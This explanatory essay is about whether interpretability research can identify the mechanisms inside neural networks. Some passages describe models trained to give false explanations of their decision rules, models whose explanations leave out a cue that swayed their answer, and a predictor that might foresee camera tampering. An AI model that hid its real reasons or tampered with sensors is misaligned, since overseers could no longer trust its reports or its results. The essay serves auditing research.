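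Internal tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group that was easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results also depend on how well the auditor used its tools, so a more skilled auditor might do better with the same access. In one case, an internal tool pointed to features of programming tests directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed it.

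Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for whether a model's explanations of its decisions are true, which also affects such comparisons. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information, such as the car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these. Some models were trained to give their true rule as an explanation, some to give a false one, and some to give no explanation. An automated auditor was given ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

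When the systems' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining the systems' internals. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each piece of information improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected what information was present rather than whether the decision depended on it.

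Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal reading can help. Let I be the information that the reading provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the recorded decisions, the explanation and the new case, measured in natural units. For an auditor who makes the best use of everything available, the reading can raise accuracy by at most

√(I/2)

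To raise it by five percentage points, a reading must therefore provide at least 0.005 units of new information. A reading that only repeats the model's truthful explanation provides no new information, even if the reading comes directly from the model's internals.

How researchers train their test models can also change the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the released *Pando* models had become worse at ordinary conversation, so they retrained 80 of them with the same rules but a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into words, had previously shown no reliable benefit. After the retraining, it tended to improve most in the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some internal tools may have failed partly because the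 test models were damaged.

In both benchmarks, the auditor had to name a behaviour or predict a decision. Both tasks concern the input–output function, so we should expect an outside auditor to do well if it asks the right questions. Neither benchmark scored the auditor on how the network carried out its rule. Zhong and colleagues trained their models on rules in the form of decision trees, but they explicitly do not claim that the models store the rules that way.

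### Checking an explanation that someone already has

An auditor has to find the right explanation as well as test it. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier counted explanations for the exclusive-or networks, studied testing separately in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a small transformer and the same 6502 chip. They wrote the map between each system and its explanation by hand, then made false versions by altering the system, the map or the explanation. They tested which of more than thirty measures could distinguish the valid explanations from the false ones.

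Some measures were unreliable, namely those of how well an explanation matched a system's outputs and those of how much information the explanation's variables shared with the system's internal states. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but they differed from one another. In six further tests with subtle errors, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. It checks the final output, so it can miss a mistake about an intermediate variable.

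The only measures that detected all six were two versions of a new one, the *causal abstraction error*. In the notation used earlier for the detailed system L and the simple model H, it is roughly

average over i of D( τ(Run(L with i)), Run(H with ω(i)) )

where D measures how far apart two results are. An exact abstraction has an error of 0. The average also includes interventions on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if the explanation is right to omit them. Suppose a box computes y = a ⊕ h, where h is an inner wire that is always 0 in normal use, and an explanation omits h and claims that y = a. No change to a will expose the mistake, but setting h to 1 will. When Méloux and colleagues left out this kind of intervention, their measure missed two of the six errors.

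In most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a false explanation reliably, but rare errors take more. For transformers that ranked a list of numbers, the researchers tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happens once in n cases for lists of length n, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5n interventions. At that rate, an error that appears in one intervention in a million would take about 2.5 million interventions to detect, so intervening at random does not solve the combination lock problem.

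The new measure did well on a benchmark its own designers built, so it needs testing on other systems. Intervening on omitted parts can also push a system into states it never normally enters, which sometimes made valid explanations look worse. More importantly, the researchers supplied the correct maps. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still make a false explanation pass, as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues did.

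### Where outside evidence was enough

The two studies of the 6502 chip gave such different results because they set different tasks. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and hoped a description of it would emerge from the data, but none did. Méloux and colleagues started with a correct description and could confirm it with a modest number of interventions. Jonas and Kording had expected the right structure to be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it. Knowing only part of the structure can also help. In the zebrafish model, a list of connections was enough to recover their strengths.

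Outside evidence was enough in some of the audits. Flattery and self-promotion appear in a model's ordinary answers, so an auditor can find them by talking to it. Output tests can also show that a system lacks something, such as an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer's directions implied streets that don't exist. The *Pando* models that explained themselves truthfully gave outside auditors the rule they were looking for. But those explanations were reliable because the researchers had trained the models to state their true rules. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained would need another reason to trust its explanations.

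## What would it take to identify a mechanism?

The researchers who confirmed an explanation of the 6502 chip started with a definite claim to test. Whether a claim is identifiable depends on the question, the models under consideration and the evidence, so an investigator has to specify all three. Work on a real system adds two more demands, because its parts don't come labelled with the model's variables and the experiments cover only some of the conditions that matter. Identifying a mechanism therefore requires:

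1. a precise question at a stated level of description
2. a stated class of rival models
3. interventions on which the rivals disagree
4. a restricted map from the system's parts to the model's variables
5. grounds for extending the result beyond the tested conditions

### A precise question

"What does this part of the network do?" has no definite answer until someone says what would count as one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to assign each question to one of Pearl's three layers and name the exact quantity that would answer it. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

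| Layer | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Whether the model uses them when it refuses |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Whether there are other routes to refusal, and whether the change works on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this request, which it answered? | Whether the same change would work on other requests |

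If researchers skip this step, they may use evidence for one claim to support another. A probe that predicts refusals answers the first question, but claiming to have found where the model "computes" refusal requires answering at least the second. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. This result measures ambiguous wording and doesn't show that the findings were false. They judged the strength of each claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

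Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about neural networks. An experimenter can rerun a network on the same request, with the same random numbers, and change only the activations, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting point. The open problems that Joshi and colleagues list include determining when such a rerun gives the counterfactual answer.

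Researchers have to choose their variables before they can identify a mechanism. The blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* points out that causal inference needs well-defined variables but does not supply them. If two teams study "honesty" in a model but label different sentences as honest, their results may conflict even though neither team has made a mistake.

How finely an investigator must separate the variables depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting texts into two groups requires little separation, because a mixture of internal variables can work as well as the separate variables. Steering a model, which means adding to its activations to push it towards some behaviour, requires finding the group of dimensions that carries the concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating one variable.

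### A stated class of rivals

Five variables allow 29,281 causal graphs without loops. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) gives an example in which an investigator has narrowed these to 12 and can then find the right one with at most two well-chosen experiments. An investigator who has not listed the candidate graphs can't tell which experiments are worth doing or when to stop.

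Researchers can also easily report one answer when the evidence fits several. McCormick proves that if two models produce the same data but answer a question differently, any method that always gives a single answer has at least a 50% chance of error under one of them. Let p be the probability that the method gives the first model's answer, which is the same under both models because the data are the same. The method is then wrong with probability at least p if the second model is true and 1 − p if the first is true, and one of these must be at least a half.

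McCormick therefore proposes that researchers include a "mechanism card" with every claim to have found a mechanism. The card lists their assumptions about the mechanism and about how their measurements relate to it, the questions these assumptions settle, and at least one result that would refute the explanation. A preference for simple explanations counts as an assumption too. If a question is only partially identified, researchers should report all the answers that remain possible, such as "three or five gears".

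Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers who study neural networks seldom state such assumptions in full. Lin and Liu take economics as their model, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally says early on what justifies the claim. They report on ten deliberately chosen papers, assessed by a single coder. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how much the output changes when someone alters a part, as support for a causal claim without stating what else has to be true. Another three also treated such a measure as support, but with some caveats.

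Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again reported no such section in any. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't include a section from the main text, so the extension adds little to the result for the first ten. The two coders also agreed on only 57% of their ratings for the disclosure of assumptions. The audit is reasonable evidence of a habit in some prominent papers, but not of how common it is.

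One of the ten papers identified a circuit in the language model GPT-2 for sentences like the one about Juana and the mango. Lin and Liu list three assumptions that it should have stated:

- The circuit includes every route by which the model finds the right name.
- Swapping activations does not switch on a route that is normally idle.
- The score used in the experiments captures the behaviour of interest.

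Under one proposal, authors would number their assumptions in a section of the paper, say how to test each one or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Its proponents accept that such sections could become boilerplate, but a reader who disputes a result would still know which assumption to check.

### Interventions on which the rivals disagree

More data help only if the results depend on which rival explanation is true. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Interventions can also fail to distinguish between explanations. If lamp X either drives lamp Y or has no connection with it, forcing Y on and off can't show which is true, because X behaves the same way in both cases.

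Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find a whole causal graph. Each experiment randomises some variables, as if by a separate coin flip for each, and records the rest. What it shows about two lamps depends on how many of them it randomises:

- If it randomises exactly one, it shows whether that lamp directly affects the other.
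- If it randomises neither, it shows whether they have a direct link, but often not the direction.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the link between them.

To determine the causal relation between two lamps, the experimenter can randomise each lamp in a separate experiment, or randomise one lamp in one experiment and leave both alone in another.

If each experiment randomises only one variable, N variables (for N above two) take N − 1 experiments in the worst case, so eight lamps take seven. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables, the figure is

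⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight lamps, A to H, then take four experiments:

| Experiment | Lamps to randomise |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | None |

For any two lamps, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one but not the other. With C and D, experiment 1 leaves both alone and shows whether they are linked, and experiment 3 randomises only D and shows whether the link runs from D to C. The first three experiments all randomise H, which hides any effect of the other lamps on it, so a fourth is necessary. Without H, three experiments would be enough for the other seven lamps.

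If the experimenter can randomise at most two lamps at a time, eight lamps take five experiments. Randomising more variables at once saves more experiments as the number of variables grows. A thousand variables take 999 experiments if each randomises only one variable, but only ten if each can randomise up to about half of them. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) notes that randomising half the variables at once may not be practical.

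The worst case is a graph with a link between every pair of variables. The counts assume that there are no loops, hidden common causes, or selection bias in the recorded cases, and that the data are faithful to the graph. They also assume that the experimenter learns exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, which would take unlimited data.

Hidden common causes make a mechanism much harder to identify. Eberhardt (2013) proves in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that N variables can then require N experiments, including one that randomises all but one of the variables. For eight lamps, that can mean eight experiments, including one that randomises seven lamps at once.

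Sometimes no set of experiments on the visible variables is enough to identify the mechanism. In another of Eberhardt's examples, X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X may also affect Z directly. With Y on and X off, Z is on with probability 0.8. Turning X on changes this to 0.825, 0.775, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on two hidden coin flips. The four values average 0.8, so an experimenter who can't set the hidden coins sees no direct effect of X on Z. A model without that effect gives the same results in every possible experiment on X, Y and Z.

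If all the relations are linear, one-variable experiments are enough to identify the mechanism. Suppose that raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5, and raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.4. The route through Y then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to X's effect on Z. If the total measured effect is 0.5, a direct link must supply the other 0.3. To draw this conclusion, the experimenter has to know that the relations are linear.

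Knowing the right graph may not be enough to explain how a system works. Circuits A and B differ only in their equations. In both graphs, each input affects both inner wires, and both inner wires affect the output. The code for a neural network already gives the graph of units and connections, so the number of experiments needed to find a graph matters more for brains, cells and economies. Investigators of those systems also have more reason to worry about hidden common causes.

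### Controls for the intervention's side effects

An intervention may change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable under study. In that case, a rival model without the variable predicts the change too. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for this problem and applies it to language models' explanations of their own answers.

The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The transcripts don't show whether the process that writes the explanation doesn't use the cue or uses it without mentioning it.

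Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of internal evidence that the explanation uses the cue, each with its own control:

| Evidence | Innocent reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network account for most of the effect | These parts matter for writing any text | Other parts of equal general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the output | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
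| A direction in the activations reveals the cue and changes the output | The model stores the cue there but doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

Only the excess over the control counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of its control

In the most striking case, the cue's direction had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. A direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the cue named, though the first comparison alone would often pass for proof. None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three models of the main analysis. The fourth model passed one test, but the intervention and its control had made changes of different sizes, which could explain the result.

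Under this standard, a failed control means only that the mechanism has not been established. The cue might still affect the explanation through a part of the network that nobody tested. The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they could try every layer and report only the one that worked.

### A restricted map

If researchers can use any reversible map from a network's activations to a model's variables, rival explanations can all pass the same intervention tests. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the choice of map as essentially unconstrained in current work and proposes taking constraints from theories of language. This could help with questions about grammar, as long as researchers fix the constraints before they see which maps succeed.

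A restriction may also be too weak to single out one map. A *sparse autoencoder* describes a network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often treat these features as the network's own variables. Leask and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. So at least one set of features was incomplete, or the two sets divided up the activations differently.

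According to Joshi and colleagues, different sets of features can fit the activations about equally well. One set may have separate features for speech and music, while another has two features that each mix them. Preferring sparse descriptions narrows the choice but does not guarantee a unique answer. More varied data can help. If every film review is favourable and every restaurant review is hostile, the data can't separate opinion from topic. Adding some hostile film reviews and favourable restaurant reviews would make this possible.

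### Grounds for going beyond the tested conditions

Suppose that an intervention makes a language model refuse 80% of harmful requests that users make directly and 40% of those they disguise as role-play. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the model refuses 60% overall. If only a quarter of the requests in real use are direct, we can predict a rate of

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

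This prediction assumes that the intervention works equally well on each type of request in both settings, and that there are no other types. A new kind of disguise would violate the second assumption, and the 60% from the test gives no information about requests disguised that way. The theory of *transportability*, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, deals with when a causal effect measured in one setting carries over to another.

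Without such grounds, a result can hold in every test and fail soon afterwards. Joshi and colleagues list examples from language models, including probes that fail on new kinds of text and edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

McCormick demonstrates the problem with simulated peas. Sixty small neural networks were trained to predict the offspring of round yellow hybrids crossed with one another. McCormick then tested them on a new cross, between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Even the networks with nearly the best scores on the familiar cross gave different predictions for the new one. On average, the four probabilities each of these networks predicted differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095. Another sixty networks were also trained on other crosses, with the data labelled by cross, and for the best of these the figure was 0.029. Their predictions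 were closer because their training included the cross in question, so the result doesn't show that networks can extrapolate to crosses they weren't trained on.

### Can anyone tell the mechanisms apart in reasonable time?

Evidence may settle a question in principle even if the calculation needed to answer it would take too long. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center considers a program that gives the same output for two different reasons. It asks whether someone with full access to the program's internals would always have a fast way to tell which reason applies to a given input.

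An AI system that predicts the results of actions might predict that a camera will show happy people either because the people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the camera. The difference matters if a planner chooses actions by what the camera will show, because it could choose an action that leads to tampering.

ARC's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a smaller number a, divide aⁿ by n, and check whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

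Fermat's primality test checks whether aⁿ − a is a multiple of n. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every integer a if n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by coincidence because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Someone who watched every step of the test would see both kinds of number pass, but couldn't tell from the steps which reason applied. Finding the number's factors would reveal the reason, but that can take far too long for very large numbers.

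In this case, a fast method exists. The Miller–Rabin test also looks at square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ must be a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, that remainder could only be 1 or 560. It is 67, so 561 is not prime. But nobody knows an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the Miller–Rabin test, and ARC notes that people had the Fermat test long before they had Miller–Rabin.

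The post's author had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known fast method could distinguish. Even so, the author's rough personal guess was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to prove a theorem.

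If no fast method exists for some system, better tools for reading its internals would not solve the problem, because the tools would have to include such a method. ARC suggests other responses, such as making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to do the intended task.

### When prediction and control are enough

These requirements are demanding, and many decisions don't depend on meeting them. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues (2025), who want to judge interpretability research by its success on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Successes of this approach include using concepts extracted from a chess program to help grandmasters improve, and steering a language model to refuse requests. Neither result depends on showing that the researchers found the variables the system uses.

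Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, so the evidence has to rule out explanations under which it wouldn't. This is a good reply when no one can measure the real goal directly, but a weaker one when someone can and can keep doing so.

For a long time, many people blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air. McCormick notes that foul surroundings did predict disease, and that sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. A city deciding whether to clear away its waste could make the right choice even though the theory had the wrong mechanism. But the theory would have misled a city choosing between removing a smell and changing its water supply during a cholera outbreak.

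Careful outside tests can also reveal facts about a mechanism that scores miss. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A record of what they said would show the difference. The paper also describes learned controllers for walking robots that scored about as well as a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. This showed that the learned controllers depended on their sensors. Cherep and colleagues want such tests to complement the study of internals, not replace it.

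Prediction and control are therefore enough when people can measure the results in the conditions where they will use the system, and can correct mistakes before they do much harm. A company choosing between two programs for sorting customer emails can try both on a random sample of its own emails. A regulator can measure how much a type of car pollutes by testing a sample of those cars on the road, whatever their software does.

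The mechanism matters when a decision depends on a change that nobody has tried. A regulator deciding whether to approve a repair to a Volkswagen needs to know what activates the test mode and which engine settings it affects, since a repair that removes one trigger might leave another. The mechanism also matters when a single failure would be too harmful to wait for, because sampling can't rule out a rare trigger.

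Some questions are about the mechanism. If a loan applicant asks whether a program's written explanation was based on what produced its decision, the bank has to look inside the program to answer her. If she only asks whether her postcode affected the decision, the bank can run the application again with a different postcode.
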